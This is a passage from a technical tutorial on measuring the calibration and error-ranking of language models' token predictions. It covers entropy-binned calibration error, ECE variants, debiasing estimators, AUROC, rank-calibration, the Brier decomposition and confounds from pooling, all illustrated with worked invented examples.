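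Because errors within a document can be correlated, it is better to sample more documents, even if that means taking fewer tokens from each. If the correlation is just 0.01, a million tokens from 2,000 documents of equal length determine the error rate about as precisely as 167,000 independent tokens would. A million tokens from ten such documents are only as informative as about 1,000 independent tokens. Near-copies should count as one document when resampling, because if twenty newspapers print the same agency report, the model will make the same mistakes in all twenty.

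## Sort tokens into bins and compare predicted with observed error

To see how the error rate changes with entropy, we need several groups of tokens in order of entropy. Starting from the stored table, the procedure is:

1. Sort all tokens by entropy and cut the list into ten bins of equal size (deciles). Keep tokens with exactly the same entropy together, even if the bins then differ a little in size.
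2. In each bin, average the entropy, the surprisal, 1 minus the confidence, and the top-1 errors. The average of 1 minus the confidence is the bin's implied error, and the share of top-1 errors is its observed error.
3. Subtract the implied error from the observed error. A positive gap means that the model is overconfident in that bin.
4. Multiply the size of each gap, ignoring its sign, by the bin's share of all tokens, and add up the results. The sum is the binned calibration error.
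5. Divide the observed error by the implied error in each bin, and check whether the observed error exceeds the upper limit for the bin's entropy.
6. Repeat all of this on resampled documents to get error bars.

### The ten-bin example

The table below applies the procedure to 100,000 invented tokens, 10,000 in each bin. The last column gives the highest error rate a calibrated model could have at the bin's mean entropy. For mean entropies up to 1 bit, this maximum is half the entropy.

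| Bin | Mean entropy (bits) | Implied error | Observed error | Gap (points) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.8% | +0.7 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.7% | 1.5% | +0.8 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3% | 4% | +1 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 9% | 10% | +1 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 19% | 20% | +1 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.7 | 31% | 31% | 0 | 69% |
| 7 | 2.5 | 43% | 43% | 0 | 82% |
| 8 | 3.4 | 55% | 54% | −1 | 91% |
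| 9 | 4.5 | 67% | 66% | −1 | 96% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 82% | 81% | −1 | 99% |

The absolute gaps add up to 7.5 percentage points. Each bin holds a tenth of the tokens, so the binned calibration error is 0.75 percentage points, or 0.0075. That looks excellent, at about half of GPT-2 small's error on newspaper editorials.

The lowest bin is much worse than this average suggests. The model makes 80 errors there, but its confidence implies only 10. A calibrated model could make at most 50 at that entropy, so the bin fails the half-entropy test. It fails by about four standard errors if the misses are independent. In the second bin, the model makes 150 errors where its confidence implies 70, but the bin passes because its limit is 250.

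The average is taken over gaps in percentage points, so a predicted error of 0.1% against an observed 0.8% adds no more to it than 50% against 50.7%. Perfect calibration in the lowest bin would have reduced the calibration error only from 0.0075 to 0.0068. But someone who lets low-entropy tokens through unchecked will get eight times as many errors as the model's confidence implies. The whole table, with the ratio of observed to predicted error in each bin, is therefore worth publishing alongside the average.

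### Three ways to calibrate entropy

The ten-bin example uses the first way, which groups tokens by entropy only and calculates the predicted error rate from the confidence.

We can also compare each bin's mean entropy with its mean surprisal, since both are in bits. If the model's probabilities are right, entropy is the expected surprisal, so the two means should agree, apart from sampling noise.

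In the lowest bin, mean entropy and mean surprisal don't match. If the actual token at each of the 80 errors had a probability of about 0.001, its surprisal was about 10 bits, and the errors alone contribute 80 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.08 bits per token, while the entropy predicts 0.01. Spread over all 100,000 tokens, the excess is 0.007 bits. The overall mean entropy is 2.04 bits, so comparing the two averages for the whole text would hardly reveal the problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) plots an entropy calibration error against log loss for whole model families, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Comparing the averages bin by bin is more useful for finding confident mistakes.

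A model can also fail the surprisal test when its predicted error rate is exactly right. Suppose it gives 0.99 to one token and practically all of the remaining 0.01 to a second, so the entropy is 0.08 bits. The top token is wrong 1% of the time, as predicted, but the actual token is then always a third one, to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 100,000. Mean surprisal is 0.18 bits, more than twice the entropy, because the model's probabilities for the alternatives are wrong. The test's sensitivity to such tokens is also a drawback, since a few with surprisals of 20 bits or more can dominate a bin's average.

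The third way is to fit a curve that turns entropy into an error rate. The simplest version, histogram binning, assigns each new token the observed error rate of the bin its entropy falls in. A new token with 0.01 bits of entropy would get an error rate of 0.8%, whatever the model's confidence. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, improve on this for confidence scores. They first fit a smooth function to the data, then divide its output into bins and use the function's average in each bin. The fitted values within a bin vary less than the individual right and wrong outcomes, so their average is more stable. Using 1,000 data points from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and 100 bins per class, they got a calibration error 35% lower than with histogram binning. The method should also work with entropy as the input.

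A fitted curve corrects the model's error estimates, so accurate estimates after the correction don't show that the model was calibrated before it. The curve also needs testing on documents not used to fit it, and it may not work for another model, temperature or kind of text.

### Why a fixed formula fails

A fixed formula such as 1/(1 + H) can't replace fitting when we convert entropy into confidence, because a probability can't depend on the unit in which we measure entropy. The formula does give 1 at zero entropy and fall as entropy rises. But it turns an entropy of 1 bit into a confidence of 0.50, and the same entropy in nats, 0.693, into 0.59.

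Applying the formula to the mean entropies in the ten-bin example gives a calibration error of 0.175 in bits and 0.117 in nats, both far above the 0.0075 we get from the model's own confidence. The formula also hides the miscalibration in the worst bin, where the mean entropy is 0.01 bits. It gives an error rate of 1.0% for that bin, close to the observed 0.8%, while the model's confidence implies 0.1%.

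Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, apply this formula to the average entropy of whole answers from five models. Across six benchmarks they report a mean ECE of 0.391, ranging from 0.110 on school mathematics to 0.632 on a mathematics competition. They acknowledge that the formula doesn't give a true probability of being correct, but argue that comparisons between models and tasks still hold. That is doubtful, because if a model's average entropy is 0.25 on both easy and hard problems, the formula gives a confidence of 0.8 on both. If the model solves 90% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.6, so the calibration error mostly measures how hard the problems are.

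One of the uncertainty measures in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) is entropy divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This removes the dependence on units, but 1 minus the result still isn't a forecast of the error rate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each would get a "confidence" of 0.94.

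No formula can work for every distribution, because distributions with the same entropy can have different confidences.

### ECE, classwise ECE and Full-ECE

The expected calibration error has the same form as the binned error in step 4, but it normally sorts tokens by confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) |Aₘ − Cₘ|

Here N is the number of tokens, nₘ is the number in bin m, Aₘ is the share of that bin's tokens the model predicts correctly, and Cₘ is the model's average confidence on them. The gap between accuracy and confidence is the same size as the gap between observed and implied error, so only the way tokens are sorted into bins differs.

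Binning tokens by confidence can hide miscalibration that binning by entropy reveals. Suppose a model gives its top candidate a probability of 0.9 on 2,000 tokens. On half of them it gives the other 0.1 to a single candidate, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. On the rest it spreads the 0.1 evenly over 1,000 candidates, for an entropy of 1.47 bits. If the model is right 95% of the time in the low-entropy group and 85% in the high-entropy group, a confidence bin mixes the groups and shows 90% accuracy at 0.9 confidence, which looks perfectly calibrated. Entropy bins separate the groups and show a 5-point gap in each. A study of how entropy relates to error should therefore bin by entropy, and also report the usual ECE for comparison with other work.

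ECE uses only the most likely token. Classwise ECE repeats the calculation for every token in the vocabulary and averages the results:

cw-ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (nₘₖ / N) |Aₘₖ − Cₘₖ|

K is the size of the vocabulary, and nₘₖ is the number of positions where token k gets a probability in the range of bin m. At those positions, Aₘₖ is how often k is the actual token and Cₘₖ is its average probability. The trouble is that most tokens are too rare for this, as Liu and colleagues found in their test set. Their Full-ECE pools all tokens of the vocabulary before comparing:

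Full-ECE = Σₘ (n\*ₘ / N) |A\*ₘ − C\*ₘ|

The stars mean that the bin contains every candidate with a probability in that range, whichever token it is. Multiplied out, the formula compares the number of actual tokens that came from each range of probabilities with the total probability the model placed there. Full-ECE can reach 2 because the formula divides by the number of positions, not by the much larger number of candidates, so it is not on the same scale as ordinary ECE.

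Liu and colleagues tested how much the two whole-distribution measures depend on the number of bins. They computed both with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 equal-width bins and divided the standard deviation of the seven results by their mean:

| Model | Variation of Full-ECE | Variation of classwise ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 7.6% | 40.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.4% | 44.9% |

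Full-ECE is clearly more stable, so two people who choose different bins will get similar results. But stability doesn't show that the measure is correct. Suppose that at half of all positions a model gives "is" 0.7 and "was" 0.3, and "is" is right 90% of the time. At the other half it gives "was" 0.7 and "is" 0.3, and "was" is right 50% of the time. Over all positions, candidates with probability 0.7 are right 70% of the time and those with 0.3 are right 30% of the time. Full-ECE is therefore 0 with any of the seven bin counts, although each of these probabilities is off by 0.2. Classwise ECE detects the error, but averaging over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens reduces it to 0.000004.

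Liu and colleagues also found that Full-ECE fell steadily during the training of Baichuan 2 7B. They count this in its favour because, they argue, the score on a good measure should improve as the model does. This is weak support, since a more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated.

Pooling tokens hid a problem of this kind in older translation systems. In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) measured calibration separately for the end-of-sentence marker. When one English–German system predicted this marker with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time, much worse than for other tokens. A separate check is feasible for any token common enough, such as a comma or an end marker.

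Kumar and Sarawagi reject pooling all candidates equally and instead weight each by its probability. Their example compares the distributions 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0, 0.5, 0.5, where the first token is the actual one. They report a weighted error of 0.42 for the first distribution and 0.5 for the second. But the terms for the first are 0.24, 0.01 and 0.25, which add up to 0.50, so both distributions have the same weighted error. Full-ECE does distinguish them, giving 1.2 and 2.0. Weighting also wouldn't help with "is" and "was", since the errors there still cancel.

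### Equal widths or equal counts

Many papers divide the confidence range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. For language models, this puts a large share of the tokens into the top bin. Suppose the tokens with confidence above 0.9 are exactly those in the three lowest-entropy bins of the ten-bin example. Together they have 380 implied errors and 630 observed ones, a ratio of 1.7, which hides the eightfold excess in the lowest bin. Equal-width entropy bins have a similar problem. Ten of them covering 0 to 16.6 bits would put about half of the 100,000 tokens into the lowest bin and leave the highest ones almost empty.

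Bins with equal numbers of tokens avoid both problems, and they also reduce bias in the estimated calibration error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated data resembling the output of ten image classifiers, so the true calibration error was known. Equal counts gave less bias than equal widths for every binned measure they tried. Deciles are therefore a sensible default for tokens. If the lowest decile matters most, it can be split further, as long as each part contains enough errors to estimate a rate.

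### Too few bins, too many bins

Binning introduces two kinds of error, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Gaps of opposite sign can cancel within a bin, and each bin's averages contain sampling noise. Using more bins reduces the cancelling but increases the noise.

With all 100,000 tokens of the example in a single bin, the implied error is 30.98% and the observed error 31.13%, so the calibration error is only 0.0015. Two bins of 50,000 give the same 0.0075 as ten bins, because the model is overconfident throughout the lower half and never overconfident in the upper half, so nothing cancels within either bin. Overconfidence and underconfidence could still cancel inside each of the ten bins, though. Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning can lower the calibration error but not raise it. They also show that for any choice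 of bins there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In their test of an image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

Sampling noise works in the other direction. Even a perfectly calibrated model will make slightly more or fewer errors in each bin than its confidence implies. Since the ECE ignores signs, these chance gaps add up. If the model in the example were perfectly calibrated, its expected ECE with ten bins would be roughly:

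| Tokens | Tokens per bin | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.026 |

With 10,000 tokens, chance alone would produce about 0.0075, the same as in the example. Sorting the 100,000 tokens into 1,000 bins would be as bad as sorting 1,000 tokens into ten, because both leave 100 tokens per bin. These figures assume independent errors, and clustering of errors within documents makes the figures larger.

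We can find this noise level for any dataset by simulation. We keep the model's confidences, mark each token as an error with a probability of 1 minus its confidence, and compute the ECE. After a thousand repetitions, we know what ECE to expect from a calibrated model. In a simulation with evenly spread confidences, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 samples to detect a miscalibration of 2%. With fewer than 500 samples, they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%.

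### Remedies for the bias

The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts the noise expected in each bin's squared gap. In a bin with n tokens and an observed error rate of r, chance adds about r(1 − r)/(n − 1) on average. In the ten-bin example, the average squared gap is 0.000071 and the correction is 0.000014. The correction lowers the square root, which is the final estimate, from 0.0084 to 0.0076. Both values are larger than the averages of plain gaps would be, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. With the same percentages but only 10,000 tokens, the correction would be 0.00014, about twice the average squared gap. The corrected average would then be negative, which means the data don't show any miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of samples the debiased estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins,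 whereas the uncorrected estimator needs a number proportional to the number of bins.

Roelofs and colleagues propose the monotone sweep, which chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-count bins and increases the number by one until accuracy falls from one bin to the next-higher confidence bin. That fall is probably due to noise, so the sweep uses the previous number of bins. In their simulations, the sweep was more accurate than the debiased estimator for realistic, miscalibrated models, but less accurate for perfectly calibrated ones. Moore and colleagues used the sweep for all their calibration measurements on 30 open-weight language models.

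The sweep is less suitable for bins sorted by entropy. It assumes that true accuracy rises steadily with confidence, which is reasonable, but a calibrated model can be right more often at higher entropy. A fall in the error rate from one entropy bin to the next may therefore be real rather than noise. It is safer to fix the entropy bins in advance and use the sweep only for ordinary ECE.

Even without noise, a tiny change in confidence can change the ECE greatly. Suppose a model gives a confidence of exactly 0.5 at every position, and is always right at half of them and always wrong at the rest. Its ECE is 0. If the confidences change to 0.499 where it is right and 0.501 where it is wrong, the unbinned ECE jumps to about 0.5. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) removes such jumps by smoothing. At each confidence level, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence over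 nearby tokens, giving closer ones more weight, and then adds up the absolute values of these averages over the whole range. Increasing the smoothing width always lowers the result, so the two are equal at exactly one width. SmoothECE is the result at that width, and the user doesn't have to choose a number of bins.

Nakkiran and colleagues used SmoothECE to measure the calibration of language models' answers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that it is easy to confuse with an older measure, also called smooth ECE, which uses a fixed width of 0.01. SmoothECE wouldn't solve the problem of the lowest bin. With a width of around 0.007, it would blend tokens with confidences of 0.999 and 0.993, and the result is still an average over all tokens.

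*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) avoids both bins and smoothing. It sorts the predictions by confidence, takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each, multiplies neighbouring differences, and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same confidence, so a shared miscalibration makes the products positive on average, while independent chance deviations cancel out. The expected result never exceeds the true squared calibration error. But the individual products are very noisy. In the ten-bin example, their average over 100,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of about 0.0005, several times the squared error of 0.00007 we want to detect. It would take about 20 million tokens for that error to be two standard deviations above zero. Binning needs far fewer because it averages the 10,000 outcomes in each bin before squaring.

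Chatterjee and Barber also explain that if the true accuracy can jump arbitrarily between almost equal confidences, any estimator of the squared error will in some cases be off by 0.125 on average, no matter how much data it has. Language models are unlikely to behave so erratically, but every estimate of calibration error relies on some assumption of smoothness.

Perhaps the most practical of the newer ideas is to use separate data for finding the gaps and for measuring them. With ordinary deciles, we record whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in each bin on one half of the data. On the other half, we count each bin's gap as positive if it has the same direction as before and negative if it has the opposite one, then average the gaps. Chance gaps have the same direction in both halves only about half the time, so they cancel in the average, while real miscalibration remains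 because its direction is the same in both.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) develop this into a full method in *V-ECE*, replacing the bins with a fitted curve and splitting the data repeatedly. They tested it on 176 classifiers with simulated outcomes, so the true error was known. Most estimators that used the same data for both steps overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the tests, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions that used separate data. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins still did well, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the standard version of V-ECE. The tests used classifiers for tabular data, not language models, but the method carries over because a language model's top-1 prediction is also either right or wrong. With text, each half must consist of whole documents. Otherwise, a mistake repeated within one document can appear in both halves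 and look like real miscalibration.

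## Separate calibration from accuracy and from ranking

Accuracy is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly, and calibration is how closely the error rates it implies match its actual error rates. Ranking, which papers often call discrimination, is how well entropy separates wrong predictions from right ones, regardless of the error rates the model implies. A model can be good at any one of these and bad at the other two. The table shows five invented cases, with ranking measured by AUROC. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to have lower entropy than right ones.

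| Model | Top-1 error | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: predicts overall token frequencies everywhere | 95% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: always has confidence 0.8 and the same entropy | 2% | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| C: mixes even choices with long tails | 30% | 0 | 0.26 |
| D: model C at a temperature of 0.5 | 30% | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| E: right at confidence 0.99, wrong at 0.9 | 50% | 0.46 | 1 |

Model A has learned only how common each token is. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, the model gives it a probability of 0.05 at every position and is right 5% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but nearly always wrong. Its entropy is the same at every position, so it can't be used to tell which predictions are more likely to be wrong. Mbacke and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that always gives the overall probability of the outcome. Model B, by contrast, is very accurate, but its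 confidence is far too low.

Model C uses two of the earlier distributions equally often. The first splits its probability evenly between two tokens, which gives 1 bit of entropy and an error rate of 50%. The second gives one token a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among 1,000 rare tokens, which gives 1.47 bits and an error rate of 10%. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but ranking its predictions by entropy puts the two groups in the wrong order, because the group with higher entropy has the lower error rate.

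Halving the temperature turns C into D without changing the errors. The entropy of the long-tailed distributions falls almost to zero, which puts the groups in the right order, but the top token's probability rises to almost 1 while the model is still wrong 10% of the time. Here the lower temperature improves the ranking but worsens the calibration. In other cases it can worsen the ranking too. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that entropy is a less useful uncertainty signal at low temperatures because the distributions are too sharp. It therefore uses a temperature of 0.1 to generate answers and a separate pass at 1.0 to measure entropy.

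### Spearman and AUROC on the ten-bin example

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value by its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. In the ten-bin example, the error rate rises with entropy from each bin to the next, so every d is 0 and the correlation over the bins is 1.0.

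Over the 100,000 individual tokens, the rank correlation between entropy decile and error is only 0.58. Many tokens are tied, because there are only ten deciles and each token is either right or wrong, so we give tied tokens their average rank and compute the correlation directly from those ranks.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The example has 31,130 errors and 68,870 correct predictions, which make about 2.1 billion pairs of one error and one correct prediction. The error is in the higher entropy decile in 82.5% of these pairs, and both tokens are in the same decile in another 6.5%. Counting those ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.825 + 0.033 = 0.86.

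The correlation over bins is so much higher because averaging removes the variation between tokens. In the sixth bin, 31% of the predictions are wrong and 69% are right, though all have similar entropy, and the correlation over bins uses only the 31% average. With enough tokens per bin, even a tiny trend gives a perfect correlation. If the error rate rose from 30.0% in the first bin to 30.9% in the tenth, in steps of 0.1 points, the Spearman correlation over bins would still be 1.0. Over tokens it would be 0.006, and AUROC would be 0.504.

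A result that comes only from bins is therefore hard to interpret. In *SpeLLM*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2025) modified language models to spell out the next token through several simultaneous outputs, one per character. They sorted the predictions by average entropy into eight bins of equal width. Accuracy was 99.16% in the first bin and 65.18% in the second, and they conclude that entropy is a strong indicator of accuracy. The drop is large, but how well entropy separates right from wrong predictions also depends on how many fall into each bin. They also used a generous definition of a correct prediction, accepting a match with any of the original model's five most likely tokens.

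Spearman over single tokens has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how common errors are. If few tokens have exactly the same entropy and p is the overall error rate, then

ρ ≈ (AUROC − ½) √(12 p(1 − p))

At the example's error rate of 31%, even an entropy that separated all errors from correct predictions would give a token-level Spearman correlation of only 0.80. With the same AUROC of 0.86 but an error rate of 1%, the correlation would be about 0.12. A more accurate model can therefore have a much lower correlation even if its entropy ranks errors equally well. AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate in this way, so it is better for comparing models.

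Rank measures use only the order of the predictions, so they cannot detect predicted error rates that are too high or too low. If the model made 10 errors in the lowest bin, as its confidence implies, instead of 80, AUROC would rise only from 0.858 to 0.860.

AUROC also averages over every possible cutoff, while a user may care only about the most certain predictions. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a small Gemma model answer questions, mostly about a given passage, and compared ways of deciding which answers to accept without review. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.80, and a small classifier that used the model's internal state had an AUROC of 0.88. Despite this moderate difference, when the accepted answers had to be 95% accurate, 15% of all answers could be accepted using average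 log-probability and 62% using the classifier.

### Rank-calibration

*Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes rank-calibration, a measure between calibration and ranking. It tests whether higher uncertainty always goes with lower average quality. The uncertainty doesn't have to be a probability, so the method can compare uncertainty measures on different scales, including entropy in bits and in nats.

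The rank-calibration error, or RCE, is calculated from bins with equal numbers of items. For tokens, the steps are:

1. Find each bin's mean entropy and its accuracy.
2. For each bin, find the share of the other bins that have at least its accuracy.
3. Find the share of the other bins that have at most its entropy.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two shares and average it over all bins.

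In the ten-bin example, two of the other nine bins have higher accuracy than the third bin, and two have lower entropy. Both shares are 2/9, so their difference is 0. The difference is also 0 for every other bin, so the RCE is 0.

Huang and colleagues prove that if each outcome is simply right or wrong and the RCE is exactly 0, there is one strictly decreasing curve that turns the uncertainty into a calibrated confidence. Entropy can then be converted into an error rate without changing the order of the tokens. Whether the model's own confidence is calibrated is a separate question. They also prove that for any two values above 0 and up to ½, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

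RCE doesn't measure the size of the predicted error or the strength of the trend. The lowest bin's eightfold excess has no effect on it, and the error rates from 30.0% to 30.9% would also score a perfect 0. But a tiny change in error rate can change RCE if it reverses the order of two bins. If the lowest bin's error rate were 1.4%, RCE would still be 0, but at 1.6%, just above the second bin's 1.5%, it would be 0.022.

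RCE also doesn't distinguish a measure unrelated to quality from one that ranks everything backwards. By the exact definition, both have an RCE of ½. In a sample, the bins of an unrelated measure fall in random order, which gives an average RCE of about 0.37 with ten bins. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate still lacks a thorough statistical analysis. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) re-examined their data with a generalisation of AUROC. On one question set, several values of this measure for two Llama 2 models were below ½, so answers with higher uncertainty tended to be better. On two other sets, the values for all 120 combinations of model, uncertainty measure and quality score were above ½.

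Rank-calibration error (RCE) needs no cutoff for what counts as correct, which is an advantage over AUROC for whole answers but not for tokens. Studies of whole answers often score quality on a scale, for example by word overlap with a reference answer, and AUROC then needs a cutoff. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Huang and colleagues found that the answer's negative log-probability looked worse than the other uncertainty measures with a cutoff below 0.2 and best with one above 0.8. For tokens, top-1 error is already binary, so AUROC doesn't need a cutoff either.

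Rescaling the uncertainty with a smooth rising curve can't improve the rank-calibration error (RCE), because the order stays the same. Histogram binning can change the order and improve the RCE, since it may assign a lower error rate to a bin with higher entropy. Huang and colleagues applied histogram binning to semantic entropy, the entropy over the meanings of several sampled answers, and reduced the RCE from 0.177 to 0.083 on one dataset.

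### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score measures calibration and ranking together. It is the average squared difference between the predicted error rate and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. Lower is better. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives a decomposition due to Murphy (1973):

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here fₖ is the implied error in bin k, oₖ is the observed error there, and o is the error rate over all tokens. For the ten-bin example, with each bin's implied error as the prediction for all its tokens, the formula gives

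0.00007 − 0.075 + 0.214 = 0.140

The last term, uncertainty, is the score we would get by predicting the overall error rate of 31% for every token. It is 0.214 and depends only on how common errors are. The middle term, resolution, measures how far the bins' error rates are from the overall rate. At 0.075, it removes about a third of the uncertainty. It would reach the full 0.214 only if every bin contained either all correct tokens or all incorrect ones. The first term, reliability, is the penalty for predicted error rates that differ from the bins' actual rates, so lower is better despite the name.

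The reliability term is tiny because the gaps are at most one percentage point and the formula squares them. The lowest bin contributes 0.000005 to a total of 0.140, so an overall Brier score is even worse than ECE at revealing confident errors.

The decomposition is exact only if every token in a bin has the same predicted error. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a mismatch of 0.003 to 0.006 when confidence scores varied widely within bins, and at most 0.001 when they were tightly concentrated. Tokens binned by entropy can have quite different confidences, so the score computed from individual tokens won't equal the sum of the three terms.

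Two studies of whole answers show why a low calibration error is not enough. Alves and Vermeersch compared the confidence a model reports when asked with scores taken from its probabilities and internal state. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) made a similar comparison on 842 questions answered by Qwen2.5 models, and also included agreement among ten sampled answers.

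| Study | Confidence signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alves and Vermeersch | Overall accuracy, for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| | Model's reported confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| | Average token log-probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.13 |
| | Classifier on internal state | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Model's reported confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
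| | Classifier on internal state | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| | Agreement among sampled answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

In both studies, the signals with the lowest ECE have the lowest resolution, so choosing a signal by ECE would mean choosing the least informative one. The reported confidences stay close to the overall accuracy, which keeps their average error small, but they are little help in judging whether a particular answer is correct.

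Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Alves and Vermeersch rescaled the classifier's scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to known outcomes. The ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the best of all the methods, while the AUROC stayed at 0.88. Rescaling can't fix a score that ranks badly. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), rescaling reduced the ECE of average token entropy in a post-trained model from 0.182 to 0.021, but the AUROC was only 0.60.

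### Pooling easy and hard text

Entropy can seem to track errors in a mixed collection even if it is useless within each kind of text. Suppose we test a model on 1,000 tokens of news and 1,000 tokens of chemistry:

| Text | Entropy (bits) | Tokens | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.5 | 500 | 25 |
| News | 1 | 500 | 25 |
| Chemistry | 2 | 500 | 300 |
| Chemistry | 3 | 500 | 300 |

The error rate is 5% throughout the news and 60% throughout the chemistry. Within each text, the correlation between entropy and error is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. When the 2,000 tokens are pooled, the Spearman correlation is 0.53 and the AUROC is 0.81, entirely because of the difference between news and chemistry.

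Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two effects:

AUROC (pooled) = λ × AUROC (within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (between)

λ is the share of error–correct pairs in which both items come from the same group. In the example, λ is 0.33. The AUROC for pairs within a text is 0.5, and for pairs from different texts it is 0.97, so the pooled value is 0.33 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.97 = 0.81.

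With many small groups, λ is close to 0 and the pooled AUROC reflects almost nothing about differences within a group. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts whether an attempt at a mathematics problem will succeed from the model's internal state after four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.945 for a score based only on each task's difficulty for each model. Every attempt at a task gets the same score, so the AUROC within a task was exactly 0.5. Knowing which benchmark a task comes from can be enough to produce a high AUROC. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUROC of 0.806.

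*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, using five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. Entropy was calculated from the 20 most likely tokens at each position and averaged over each answer. For every model, this average was better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. For four of the five models, the AUROC among answers to the same question was close to chance or below it.

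The pooled result is still the right one for some purposes. An editor with a mixed pile of news and chemistry should check the chemistry first, and entropy would lead them to do so. Zhou and colleagues treated low certainty early in an answer as a sign that the question was hard and needed more attempts, and they gave more weight to answers with high certainty near the end. Compared with always generating 256 answers and taking a majority vote, this cut generated tokens by 82% and slightly raised accuracy. But a chemist who wants to find the errors in a chemistry text needs the result for chemistry alone.

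Pooling also makes comparisons between methods depend on the mix of data. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) notes that pooling can reverse the order that two methods have within each dataset, and relates this to Simpson's paradox. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examined 35 uncertainty methods on four datasets. For one pair of methods, shifting about 13% of the weight between the datasets was enough to make a reversal of one AUROC point possible. On a second half of the data, it took about 17%.

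Token types can have the same effect within a single document. Zhou and colleagues found that punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words, and that later pieces of a word had higher certainty than the first. If later pieces are also easier to predict, part of a pooled AUROC comes from the difference between first and later pieces. Calculating AUROC separately for each token type and each domain shows how much of the ranking remains without the differences between groups.

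### Answer length as a hidden cause

When we combine token scores into a score for a whole answer, the answer's length can create a similar illusion. Santilli and colleagues show how this happens when both the uncertainty score and the test of correctness depend on length. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris", and the model outputs "Paris" in one case and "The capital of France is Paris" in another. If every word is one token with probability 0.9, the short answer has a total probability of 0.9 and the long one 0.53, so the model seems less certain of the long one. ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, gives the short answer 1 and the long one 0.29. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the long answer counts as wrong. The evaluation then credits the uncertainty score with detecting an error, even though the long answer is correct.

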